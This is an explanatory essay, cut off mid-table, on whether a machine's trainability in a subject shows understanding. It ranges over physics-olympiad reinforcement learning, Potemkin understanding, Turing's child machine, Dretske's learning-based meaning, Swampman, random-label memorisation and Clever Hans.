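# Does being trainable in a subject show that a machine understands it?

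## What is being asked when we ask whether a taught machine understands?

Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask whether a computer system that performs well in a subject also understands it, and what would settle the matter. One familiar, informal argument is that if people can train a machine in physics or history until it answers as well as a good pupil, the machine must have understood something. A family of experiments bears on this argument, but there appears to be no established test called a trainability test. "Understanding" here means a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, e.g., how the distance an object falls depends on time and gravity. Philosophers disagree about what that grasp consists in, and much of the dispute about machines is that older disagreement.

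In a recent case from physics, Luo, Wang and colleagues (*P1-VL*, 2026) started with a language model, a neural network that engineers first train to predict text and then usually train further to answer the way they want. This one also accepts images. They trained it on 8,033 physics problems from textbooks, competition guides and past olympiads, and a program scored each answer 1 if it matched the key and 0 otherwise. They then tested the model on 13 physics olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025, all later than the olympiad problems in its training set. It reached the gold standard on 12 and silver on the other. On the 2025 International Physics Olympiad it scored 21.0, above the gold threshold of 19.7.

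These scores cover only the theory papers, and another AI model marked them. Before the physics training, the tested model already had 10 golds and 3 silvers, and its 19.8 on the 2025 international paper was just over the gold line. The training raised its average across the 13 exams from 33.9 to 39.3, so most of its performance came from earlier training. Still, it did reach this level, and others have since surpassed it. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory problems of the same olympiad.

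### The argument in steps

Someone who concludes that such a machine understands physics is relying on something like this:

1. People taught the machine a subject, S. (Disputed in part.)
2. The machine now performs in S as a good pupil does. (Disputed in some subjects, hardly in olympiad physics.)
3. When a pupil performs in S like that, we credit the pupil with understanding S. (Rarely disputed.)
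4. So the machine understands S. (Disputed.)

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that whatever justifies crediting the pupil with understanding is also present in the machine. The main disagreement is about this premise.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state most clearly what that premise requires in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in few and regular ways. A pupil who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions will reveal it. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, right and wrong. A good exam is a small set of questions chosen so that f\* is the only interpretation in F that gives every correct answer. If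 a machine's interpretation lies outside F, the machine can answer every exam question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere.

They then looked for such cases by asking seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time at producing or editing an example of it, and somewhat over a quarter of the time at judging whether a given example fitted (guessing would fail half the time). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how current systems would perform. The experiment also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which many teachers would doubt. Neither point changes the conclusion that an exam validated by experience with humans needs validating again for anything that might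 fail in different ways.

This is a reason to withhold the conclusion, but some writers take it, or results like it, as a reason to deny the conclusion. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects that cognitive capacities come in degrees, even among people, so a gap between human and machine performance does not by itself show that the machine lacks a capacity altogether. That seems right, though it shows only that the question is open. There may also be more than one question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. It grants language models abstraction and transfer but denies them the human kind of understanding. The argument from good pupils could establish at most functional understanding, since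 its only evidence is exam answers.

### Ways of teaching a machine

The first premise looks harmless, but "taught" covers several procedures that have little in common.

The simplest training method is fitting to examples. Engineers give the network an input and the right output, measure how far the network's own output is off, and adjust its weights (the internal numbers that determine what it does) to shrink the error. They repeat this many times. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), mention an image classifier whose "class 949" came from photographs that people had labelled as strawberries. Training a network to predict text works the same way, with the next piece of text as the label.

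Teaching by reward and penalty dispenses with the model answer. In the physics case the model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, eight of them in the early stages. If attempt i earned reward Rᵢ, the training rule gave it the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose three of the eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each right attempt gets about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The adjustment makes answers like the right ones more probable and answers like the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already sometimes produces unaided. It also needs answers that a program can check, so Luo and colleagues removed proofs and other open-ended questions.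 In ethics or aesthetics that would remove most of the subject, and developers there tend to rely on people's ratings of the answers.

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, used the same method without a textbook. A physics simulator generated scenes with objects such as blocks and pulleys, software turned each scene into a question, and the model received a reward if its numerical answer was within 5% of the simulator's. After training on about 6,400 questions, four models of different sizes gained between 4 and 8 percentage points on 77 real olympiad mechanics problems. A fifth, stronger model trained on half as many questions gained 4.4 points.

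Fine-tuning is any further training that changes a finished model's weights, so both of these physics projects are examples of it. Developers can also fine-tune a model on texts by continuing its training in prediction on only a chosen body of writing, such as a set of textbooks with worked solutions. The texts may be full of explanations, but that doesn't settle whether the model uses them as explanations or only gets better at continuing that kind of prose.

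Finally, a user can tell the machine something in the prompt, the text it responds to. Researchers call the use of such material in-context learning. No weights change, so the model is as it was before once the material is out of the prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that when a person gives a model hints on how to reason through a logic problem, one may ask whether the model understands the problem, or whether only the model and the person together do.

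The argument treats two different capacities as one. Trainability is the capacity to reach a set standard of performance in a subject through training. Teachability is the narrower capacity to take in explanations, corrections and reasons and use them in new cases. Suppose a pupil has worked out the motion of a block on a sliding wedge as if the two were a single body, and the teacher says that the wedge moves too, separately from the block. A teachable pupil redoes the problem and, when given a problem the next week about a ladder slipping down a wall on a movable trolley, asks which parts can move on their own. In both physics projects, the model received a number thousands of times over, but no explanation of why an answer was wrong. The olympiad results are therefore good evidence of trainability but provide little evidence about teachability either way.

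The subject taught may not have been physics. Luo and colleagues trained their largest model only on physics problems, but its scores on a separate set of olympiad-style questions rose from 57.8 to 65.5 in physics and from 61.9 to 71.3 in chemistry. The set had only 40 chemistry questions, so the larger gain in chemistry does not mean much. But the training presumably also improved a general habit of working through problems longer and more carefully.

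### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

People could know everything about how a machine was taught and how it performs, and still disagree over whether it understands. Chen and colleagues illustrate why with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION scores lower because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observations in LOOK-UP's table.

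Two imaginary scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it has the higher score. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because its formula states how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP's table at best implies it.

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how things depend on one another. Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which it consists in what the system can do. But an ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP. When asked about a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table has entries only for whole seconds. Someone who counts success on new cases as part of the ability can therefore side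 with EQUATION without examining how it works inside. If Dr Benchmark goes wrong, it is by treating one test score as the whole ability.

The two systems also differ in how they can be corrected. If the object is falling on the Moon, the keeper of EQUATION changes one number, g, to about 1.6, while the keeper of LOOK-UP must go there and measure everything again. Both systems are trainable in a sense, since one can always add rows to a table, but only EQUATION can take a general correction.

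Each account has a problem. For the ability account, the problem is that every test is finite, so it is unclear how broad an ability a set of successes reveals. The models in the simulator project trained on questions with numerical answers. Researchers then replaced the numbers with letters, which ought to matter little to anyone who understands the mechanics. All the older models improved on these questions too, but the strongest model fell from 8.8% to 8.0%. That drop may be noise, but it leaves us unsure how to describe the ability that improved.

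For model-based views, the difficulty is saying which internal properties matter and finding them. Chen and colleagues cite two networks. One was trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and researchers could recover the state of the board from its internal activity. The other was trained on taxi routes and predicted them well, but its implied street map contained impossible streets. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that findings like the Othello one now make it hard to deny language models any understanding, and grades understanding by how a network organises its computation. But an internal model counts for little if the system doesn't use it. We would hesitate to say that a man understands Newton's law of gravitation if he constantly misapplies it, even if a scan found the law encoded in his brain. In *A Model of Understanding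 in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) therefore requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to what it models, and supports reliable prediction. He thinks that current systems often meet this standard, though they fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

Some philosophers add a history requirement, that the ability or inner model was acquired in the right way.

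### Performance as evidence

A distinction that Chen and colleagues regard as crucial underlies the two doctors' quarrel. Performance may constitute understanding, in which case a good performance leaves nothing further to find out. Or it may be evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection, and then it can mislead. Examiners of humans mostly treat performance as evidence. A high score on the bar exam counts in a law graduate's favour because it usually goes with knowledge and abilities that the exam samples only thinly. In practice, nearly everyone has to treat performance as evidence to some extent. Even Dr Benchmark has to infer a wide ability from a narrow sample if he wants to say that a machine understands mechanics and not merely these 77 problems.

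How strong the evidence is depends on two quantities, and people tend to look at only one of them. Write U for "the system understands". Bayes' rule gives

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) · P(U) / [P(pass | U) · P(U) + P(pass | not U) · P(not U)].

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose P(U), the probability that a system understands, starts at 0.5, and 95% of systems that understand would pass a test. If 80% of systems that don't understand would also pass, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If only 10% of them would pass, a pass raises it to about 90%. The results differ only because the first test is easier to pass without understanding. Failing that test is far more informative than passing it, since a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

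Training aimed at a test tends to raise the rate at which machines pass it without understanding. AI researchers often quote Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Test designers can work to lower that rate. Prabhudesai and colleagues re-ran each simulated scene with one part removed or a joint made rigid. If the answer stayed the same, they discarded the question, because a model could get it right while ignoring some of the physics. They discarded about 15% of their questions this way.

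Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness if the tests are independent of one another. On the illustrative figures, 13 independent passes on the easier test would also bring the probability to about 90%. Thirteen olympiad papers in the same subject are not independent, because a trick that earns marks on one without understanding will very likely earn marks on the next.

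## Why would being teachable be a reason to credit a machine with understanding?

Teachability might be a test that few systems would pass without understanding, because a machine that applies a correction to a new case has done something its makers could not easily have prepared in advance. This argument treats learning as evidence of understanding, but some philosophers treat it as part of what understanding is. They hold that a state inside a machine means something to the machine only if the state has the right history, so a system that had never learned anything could not understand physics, however many problems it solved. The same machine can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

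### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the English mathematician who helped to found computer science, argued for teachable machines in several pieces between 1947 and 1952. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need some fifty years, provided that they discarded nothing. So he proposed to write a program for a child's mind instead, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would test one child machine after another and change the design wherever he could trace a weakness.

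The education was to start with rewards and punishments. Turing required only that whatever the machine did just before a punishment signal become less likely, and whatever it did just before a reward signal become more likely. He tried this on what he called a P-type machine, whose program starts with gaps that the machine fills provisionally as it reaches them. A "pain" input cancels the provisional entries and a "pleasure" input makes them permanent. According to Proudfoot's *Child machines*, Turing had to work with "paper machines", people following rules with pencil and paper, and he found the results disappointing. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. His method included leaving the pain input on while the machine ran, which he admitted was not much like teaching a child.

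Turing gave a general reason for the slowness. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can't receive more bits of information than there are signals, because n yes-or-no signals can single out one of at most 2ⁿ possibilities. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰, or about 2¹⁴³, possible lines of verse 30 characters long, so a pupil who knows no English needs at least 143 signals to learn one of them. Turing's example was "Casabianca", a forty-line poem that schoolchildren used to learn by heart. The same limit applies to the olympiad training that Luo and colleagues ran, where eight right-or-wrong marks on a problem carry at most eight bits of information.

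Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher could address the machine in a symbolic language. In one design he sketched, the machine has built-in logic and a store of propositions, each with a status such as established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. When the teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. If it also holds that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the order, and it is built to act on any well-established order. This design moved from trainability towards teachability, because the machine draws a conclusion from what the teacher says, whereas the P-type could only become more or less likely to repeat what it had done.

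Turing also wanted the machine to go beyond what it was taught. In a 1948 report he distinguished "discipline", which makes a machine carry out instructions reliably, from "initiative", which lets it make its own choices. A year earlier he had imagined a machine that rewrote its own instructions until nobody could have foreseen them, but still did useful work. He compared it to a pupil who had learned much from his master and added more by his own efforts. When that happens, he said in a passage Proudfoot quotes, "one is obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence". The argument is that a programmer shouldn't take credit for everything a learning machine comes to do, just as a teacher doesn't take credit for a pupil's discovery.

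This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that whatever a machine does is its programmer's doing, but it is weaker as an argument that the machine understands. A machine can be unpredictable without being clever. Turing knew this because he had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies.

Getting better with experience isn't enough either. In 1951, Anthony Oettinger ran a program in Cambridge that visited simulated shops and learned what each one stocked, so that it could later go straight to the right one. He described it as a child machine, but all it acquired was a table much like LOOK-UP's. In the 1960s, Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes containing beads that determined its moves. He adjusted the beads after each game and its play improved, but nobody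 could tell it anything.

### Correction by argument

In his radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) asked for more than improvement. He conceded that engineers could build a machine elaborate enough to do well on any range of tests, and that this would prove little. As quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), he said such a machine could be recognised because it would make the same sort of mistake repeatedly and be unable to correct itself "or to be corrected by argument from outside".

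Responding well to teaching is better evidence of understanding than passing an exam, mainly because the teacher chooses each correction after seeing the mistake. Suppose that at each step of a lesson the teacher might say any of 100 things, each calling for a different response. A machine that works only from prepared responses needs 100 of them for a lesson of one step, and 100⁵, or ten billion, for a lesson of five. Gonçalves makes the same point about conversation in general, where the storage needed for pure memorising grows exponentially with length. So a machine that responds well throughout a long lesson must have something more general than a stock of answers. That might still fall short of understanding, because the machine might only be agreeing with whoever spoke last. If it gives way to good and bad objections alike, it isn't responding to the quality of the arguments.

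The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had recently described what correction adds, by distinguishing drill from training in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In drill, a recruit repeats the same motions until they become automatic. Training includes much drill, but it also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement, so that each attempt teaches him how to make the next one better. An army can drill a soldier to put a rifle on his shoulder but has to train him to read a map. Ryle's "training" is therefore close to teachability, whereas drill is enough for trainability. Ryle thought that someone who acts intelligently is still learning as he acts.

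This doesn't apply to a language model in an obvious way. Rewarding a model over thousands of attempts seems like drill, except that the problems differ and the model doesn't end up repeating one performance. And when a user corrects the model in a prompt, the correction doesn't last beyond the conversation. But understanding shouldn't require lasting change. A physicist who lost the ability to form new memories would still understand the physics she had already learned. She could also still follow an objection during a conversation, so her case shows only that corrections don't have to last.

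John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, claimed in "Programs with Common Sense" (1959) that a program can learn only what someone could tell it. He proposed an "advice taker", a program that would draw the obvious conclusions from what people told it and what it already knew. Given that its user is at his desk, has a car at home and wants to get to the airport, it would work out that he should walk to the car and drive. People could improve the program by telling it things, even if they knew little about how it worked.

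Not all learning requires understanding. The image classifier that Chen and colleagues describe learned to pick out strawberries, though nobody could have told it anything. But a statement such as "gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong" bears on falling stones, pendulums and the range of a thrown ball. A pupil who adjusts all of these after hearing that one sentence must already connect them with gravity in roughly the right way. Since understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, this is the best reason I know of in this literature for treating teachability as a sign of it. Its strength depends on the range of things a system can take in, though, since even a thermostat accepts instruction about one number.

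Teachers also use comparisons that are not literally true. In the BBC discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952) considered whether a machine could learn from these comparisons too. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing was interested in how an analogy can "ring the bell" in someone's brain, as when a cosmologist compares the expanding universe to an inflating balloon. The pupil has to see that every galaxy recedes from every other, and that the comparison does not extend to the balloon's rubber. Turing thought that if scientists could find out how the brain does this, they could program a computer to do it.

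Half a century later, in *Return of the Imitation Game*, Michie asked for a machine "educable, both by example and by precept". (The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has since tried to define educability exactly.) Michie divided the work into collecting tools for acquiring knowledge, combining them into a "person" that knew enough language to learn from a teacher, and educating that person over a broad range of topics. In 2001 he thought researchers had the tools but not the person. Language models now accept both examples and instructions in ordinary language, so that obstacle is much smaller.

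Michie added that a pupil needs rapport with its teacher, which includes being able to chat. He based this partly on a tester who found Michie's museum-guide program boring until it could gossip, but that is evidence about what keeps a user interested. Michie also recalls that Turing had no taste for small talk and would have failed his own test, yet nobody supposes that Turing was hard to teach. Michie's claim that autistic children are almost unteachable is false, and it fits badly with Proudfoot's remark that such children seem to respond better to robot teachers than to human ones.

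### Who did the learning?

Turing's critics mostly doubted that the machine deserved the credit for what it learned. In 1952 Mays, a philosopher at Turing's own university, objected in *Can Machines Think?* that what matters is how a system arrives at a result. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page has not exercised judgement. A machine could do intelligence tests faster than schoolboys, but Mays thought nobody would seriously call it intelligent. He was right about the pin, but his objection applies far more to single results than to teachability. If we tell the man that his horse is lame and he sticks the pin in as before, we have learned something about his method without looking inside his head.

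Mays objected more specifically to the notebook comparison. He argued that a mind should be compared to the machine together with its program, which is not a blank notebook because it comes with innate ideas, put there by a programmer rather than by God. He quoted the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, who held that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand.

Turing had already conceded part of this in his 1951 talk, where he warned that someone could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built a structure intended from the start. He said this would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. Education therefore counts in the machine's favour only if it isn't a slower way of programming it.

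It is hard to say where cheating begins, since every teacher intends some result. A piano teacher wants the pupil to play in time and may even dictate the fingering. Turing presumably objected to a teacher who sets the pupil's inner workings in such detail that the answers are fixed too, and the pupil has nothing left to work out. By that standard the developers of language models mostly don't cheat, because they choose the data and the training rule but can't predict the resulting weights. Turing expected a teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil. Gonçalves concludes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, come close enough to what Turing wanted, because they have a relatively simple structure and improve by learning from data. His evidence is mainly about how performance grows with size and data. It doesn't show whether transformers can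 be corrected by argument, and Turing's complaint was about machines that can't be. Developers can also cheat on particular questions. If a model has trained on a thousand near-copies of an exam question, someone has in effect arranged its answer without setting its weights directly.

In the BBC discussion, after Turing described his experiments and how much tuition they took, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson asked whether it was Turing or the machine that was learning. Turing supposed that they both were. A teacher who keeps changing the lesson until the right answer comes out may have learned a lot about the machine, and the machine's success may depend on that knowledge. The remedy is to separate the roles, and Turing had suggested something of the kind. Proudfoot reports that Turing wanted a teacher who was interested in the project but had no detailed knowledge of the machine's workings.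 He also described letting a teaching program run for a good while and then breaking in, like a school inspector, to see what progress the machine had made.

A recent critic thinks that the project fails at its last stage, when the child should become an adult. González Fernández (2025), in *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, argues that an adult mind can notice that a rule it is following makes no sense, and that algorithms cannot, because following them takes no insight. A drunk who tries the keys on his ring one after another is carrying out an algorithm. González Fernández imagines a machine with orders to find two odd numbers whose sum is odd. It will search for ever, because

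(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1),

which is always even. A person who reflects on the task sees that it is hopeless and stops. He thinks that this takes introspection, which no algorithm can supply.

The example shows the limits of one algorithm. A different program could spend every other step looking for a proof that no such numbers exist, find the line of algebra above, and stop. No program can do this in every case, because Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But there is no reason to think that people can tell in every case either. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, implies that a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes would never end, and nobody has been able to determine by introspection whether that is true.

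Turing had also considered the broader worry that a machine's rules can't change because they describe what it will do whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules for how the machine learns stay fixed, while the more modest rules it learns can change. He drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the training rule is fixed and the weights change. González Fernández's argument is mainly about classical AI, in which people write the rules by hand, so it is unclear how much of it applies to networks. If he means that genuine revision has to involve conscious experience, he is adding a condition that teaching would not test.

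Mays complained, unfairly, that Turing had left words like "punishing" undefined, and wondered whether punishing a machine was anything more than switching its power on and off. Turing had defined reward and punishment by their effects and had said that they presupposed no feelings. But Mays's objection that machines think only by proxy still stands. He held that their symbols mean something because people write the programs and interpret the output. If that is so, a machine's words would still mean something only to us, however often it was corrected.

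### Learning as a source of meaning

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an answer to this kind of worry that centered on learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he started from the fact that some things indicate others without anyone's help, as the rings in a tree trunk indicate its age. But the rings mean nothing to the tree, and they can't be mistaken, because rings that didn't match the tree's age would not indicate it. For a state to mean something, and so to be capable of error, it needs the job of indicating something. A thermometer has that job because we gave it one, so its meaning is by proxy, as Mays thought. Dretske argued that when an animal learns, its internal states can get such jobs from the animal's own history.

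Take a young jay that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and is sick. The explanation of what it learns would go like this:

1. Some state C in the jay's brain occurs when there is a monarch in front of it. C indicates monarchs.
2. Eating monarchs makes the jay sick.
3. Learning therefore gives C control over a movement, turning away.
4. C now controls the movement because it indicates monarchs, so indicating monarchs has become its job.

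When the jay later turns away from a viceroy, an edible butterfly that looks much like a monarch, C misrepresents it as a monarch. We have to mention what C indicates to explain the jay's behavior, so the meaning makes a difference to the jay and not only to people watching it.

The metal strip in a thermostat controls the furnace because an engineer knew what the strip indicates. Dretske took a similar view of inborn reflexes, arguing that a moth has its reflex because of what happened to its ancestors, not because of what the relevant state has indicated during the moth's own life. Other philosophers with the same general approach disagree. Ruth Millikan, for instance, holds that natural selection can give inner states their functions.

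Even if Dretske is right, meeting his condition falls well short of understanding. The jay has a state that means something to it, but it doesn't grasp how the poison, the plant the caterpillar ate and the colour of the wings depend on one another. So a history of learning would be at most a precondition for understanding. The jay also acquired its state by something close to drill in Ryle's sense. Dretske's argument supports only the requirement that a system has learned somehow, which a machine can meet without being teachable.

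### Swampman and the copied model

The best-known difficulty for any view of this kind comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and goes home, where it seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it recognises nobody, since it has never met anyone, and that it means nothing by its words.

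Dretske accepted this kind of verdict. In a later book he gave the example of a car that lightning assembles out of junk. If the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move, the gauge isn't broken, because nobody and nothing ever gave it the job of showing how much fuel there is.

Swampman would still be an excellent pupil. If someone corrected him about the block on the sliding wedge in his first hour, he would take the point exactly as Davidson would have and apply it to the next problem. His teachability suggests that he understands mechanics, but on Dretske's account he understands nothing yet. His states will start to acquire functions as he learns, so by Friday he might mean something by "wedge" even though he uses the word just as he did on Monday. Many philosophers think this refutes Dretske's account. Defenders reply that intuitions about freak cases shouldn't decide a theory of real animals,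 in which this kind of organisation never appears without a history. That defence is fair in biology but weaker for software, where organisation without an individual history is routine.

Engineers train a network on one set of computers, copy the file of weights onto others, and let the copies answer the public's questions. No copy has been trained itself. If an internal state must get its function from learning in the same system that has the state, as Dretske's treatment of reflexes suggests, then the original might understand mechanics but the copies would not. Yet a copy can give the same answers as the original and take the same corrections, and engineers may have deleted the original once they had the copies. It would be absurd for understanding to depend on which computer in a data centre received the question.

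The obvious fix is to say that a copy's states inherit their jobs from the original. The copy has the weights it does because the original learned, and someone copied them because the original worked. Swampman has no such connection with Davidson, whom he resembles by accident. I think this fix is right, but if states can inherit their jobs through copying, it is hard to see why they can't inherit them through genes, and then learning by the individual is no longer what matters.

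The true counterpart of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of a match is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion, so we can ignore that case. A more realistic case is a system whose finished structure is put in by hand, as if someone had simply typed in EQUATION's formula. That system would have learned nothing, and presenting it as the product of education would be cheating in Turing's sense. But it would still handle the Moon after one change, while LOOK-UP, which consists entirely of real observations, would not.

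Chen and colleagues suggest that EQUATION does have a history, since its structure and success are good evidence that measurements of real falling objects shaped it at some point. LOOK-UP is more directly connected to real objects, but it can do so little that this connection supports only a narrow claim to understanding. They treat history as one consideration among several, which seems more sensible than making it a requirement.

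### Does a language model have the right history?

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière applied this line of thought to language models in "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023). A network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and they ask how those lists could be about anything outside the text. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one here is reference, which a state has when it is about something in the world. Roughly, they require that the model's states carry information about the world and that some process of learning or selection has given them the function of carrying it.

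Text can supply the information, because many of the people who wrote it had been in contact with what they wrote about. The job is harder to get, because training a model to predict text would seem to give its states only the job of predicting text. But developers usually then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and raters tend to prefer true ones. If a state helps the model get facts about Paris right, and training strengthens it for that reason, then tracking Paris becomes its job, much as spotting monarchs became the job of the jay's state. Mollo and Millière think that training on prediction alone may also give states such jobs in limited domains. They argue that giving a model cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to be about things in the world.

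The weak point is that raters reward what seems true to them. When most raters share a mistake about Paris, training favours states that track the mistake, so one could say that the states' job was always to track raters' beliefs. The olympiad training raises the same question in a milder form, since a program rewarded agreement with an answer key. The key and the physics nearly always agree, which is reassuring in practice, but it also leaves us little basis in the model's history for saying which of them its states have the job of tracking.

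Philosophers have debated such history requirements mainly when writing about language. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has yet developed one into a general account of understanding. Some of the writers they cite think a language model can refer to Napoleon because a chain of causes runs from Napoleon through historians and their books to the model. People refer to him through much the same chain. Critics reply that a model would also need senses and movement, or an intention to communicate.

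Chen and colleagues' most persuasive example involves an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. The system has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. It seems right that the system understands Alex and not Alex B., and if so, the difference lies entirely in its history. But the example gives no reason to think that the system would do any worse with Alex B. as a patient, or that a system without such a history would understand nobody at all, which is the claim Dretske needs about Swampman.

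The models that Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on simulated pulleys and tested on real olympiad problems are an awkward case in between. Chen and colleagues note that artificial data can improve a system's performance while weakening its link to the real world, but that when the thing to be understood is virtual, contact with it would satisfy the requirement. People who knew mechanics wrote the simulator, so what the models learned is connected to real pulleys and not only to the simulator, just as readers are connected to Napoleon through books. If such indirect links are acceptable, nearly every trained model will meet the requirement for some subject.

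Meeting this requirement also leaves much undecided about what a model has learned. Suppose every strawberry in a classifier's training photographs lay among green leaves. Training would have equally strengthened a state that responded to strawberries and a state that responded to red patches on green. The labels came from people who were looking at strawberries, so the classifier has the required causal history, but that history doesn't show which of the two it learned.

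## How can training succeed without understanding?

The strawberry classifier had something to learn, but training can succeed even when there is nothing to learn. Testing a machine on new cases reveals when this has happened, but a machine can still pass by relying on a cue its teacher never noticed. Even a machine with a sound general method may have learned a different rule from the one its teacher intended.

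### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and ships, and replaced every label with a random one. One cat might be labelled a ship and another a frog. They then trained ordinary image networks on these labels without changing any training settings.

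A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random labels. It got 9.78% of 10,000 new photographs right, where guessing would get 10%. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% accuracy in training, but it got 85.75% of the new photographs right. Similarly, a larger network trained on over a million photographs in a thousand classes got 95.20% of its random training labels right and 0.11% of the test labels.

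This is less surprising given how little information the labels contain. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, which 1.65 million adjustable numbers can easily hold. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, if each example consists of d numbers. In their proof, the first layer reduces each picture to a single number, which places all the pictures along a line, and the rest of the network produces a jagged graph that passes through the height required by each picture's label. For these photographs n is 50,000 and d is 2,352, so 102,352 weights would be enough, about a sixteenth of what the network had.

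*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) says that with random labels "there is nothing to learn", so there is nothing to understand either. Yet the network fitted its training labels perfectly. Few people would say that a machine understands something on that evidence alone. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised the answers at the back of the book will ask a question that isn't in the book.

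The network trained on true labels did well on new photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that networks only ever memorise. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and they did worse on new photographs as the share of random labels grew, but better than chance until nearly all the labels were random. They had learned a real pattern from the true labels and memorised the random ones, but the perfect training score doesn't show this difference.

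### Clever Hans

A held-out test uses cases that were not in the training material, so a pupil cannot pass it by memorising alone. The olympiad exams that Luo and colleagues used were held-out tests. But a pupil can pass such a test for the wrong reason, as the horse Clever Hans famously did.

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching his horse Hans much as he would have taught a child. He used wooden pins, a counting frame, brass numerals and a toy organ, and rewarded Hans with bread and carrots. To teach addition, he set up five pins, covered three with a cloth, and had Hans tap twice with his foot. Then he lifted the cloth, said "and", and had Hans tap three more times. He didn't drill every sum, because he wanted Hans to discover much for himself. When Hans began to solve problems he had never practised, von Osten took this as proof that Hans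 understood what numbers mean and had not just linked certain sights with certain taps.

This was a reasonable argument, and very similar to the argument that a machine understands a subject if it succeeds on new cases. Hans also answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, investigated the horse and found no trick.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under two conditions. In one the questioner knew the answer, and in the other nobody present did. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, gave these results:

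| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

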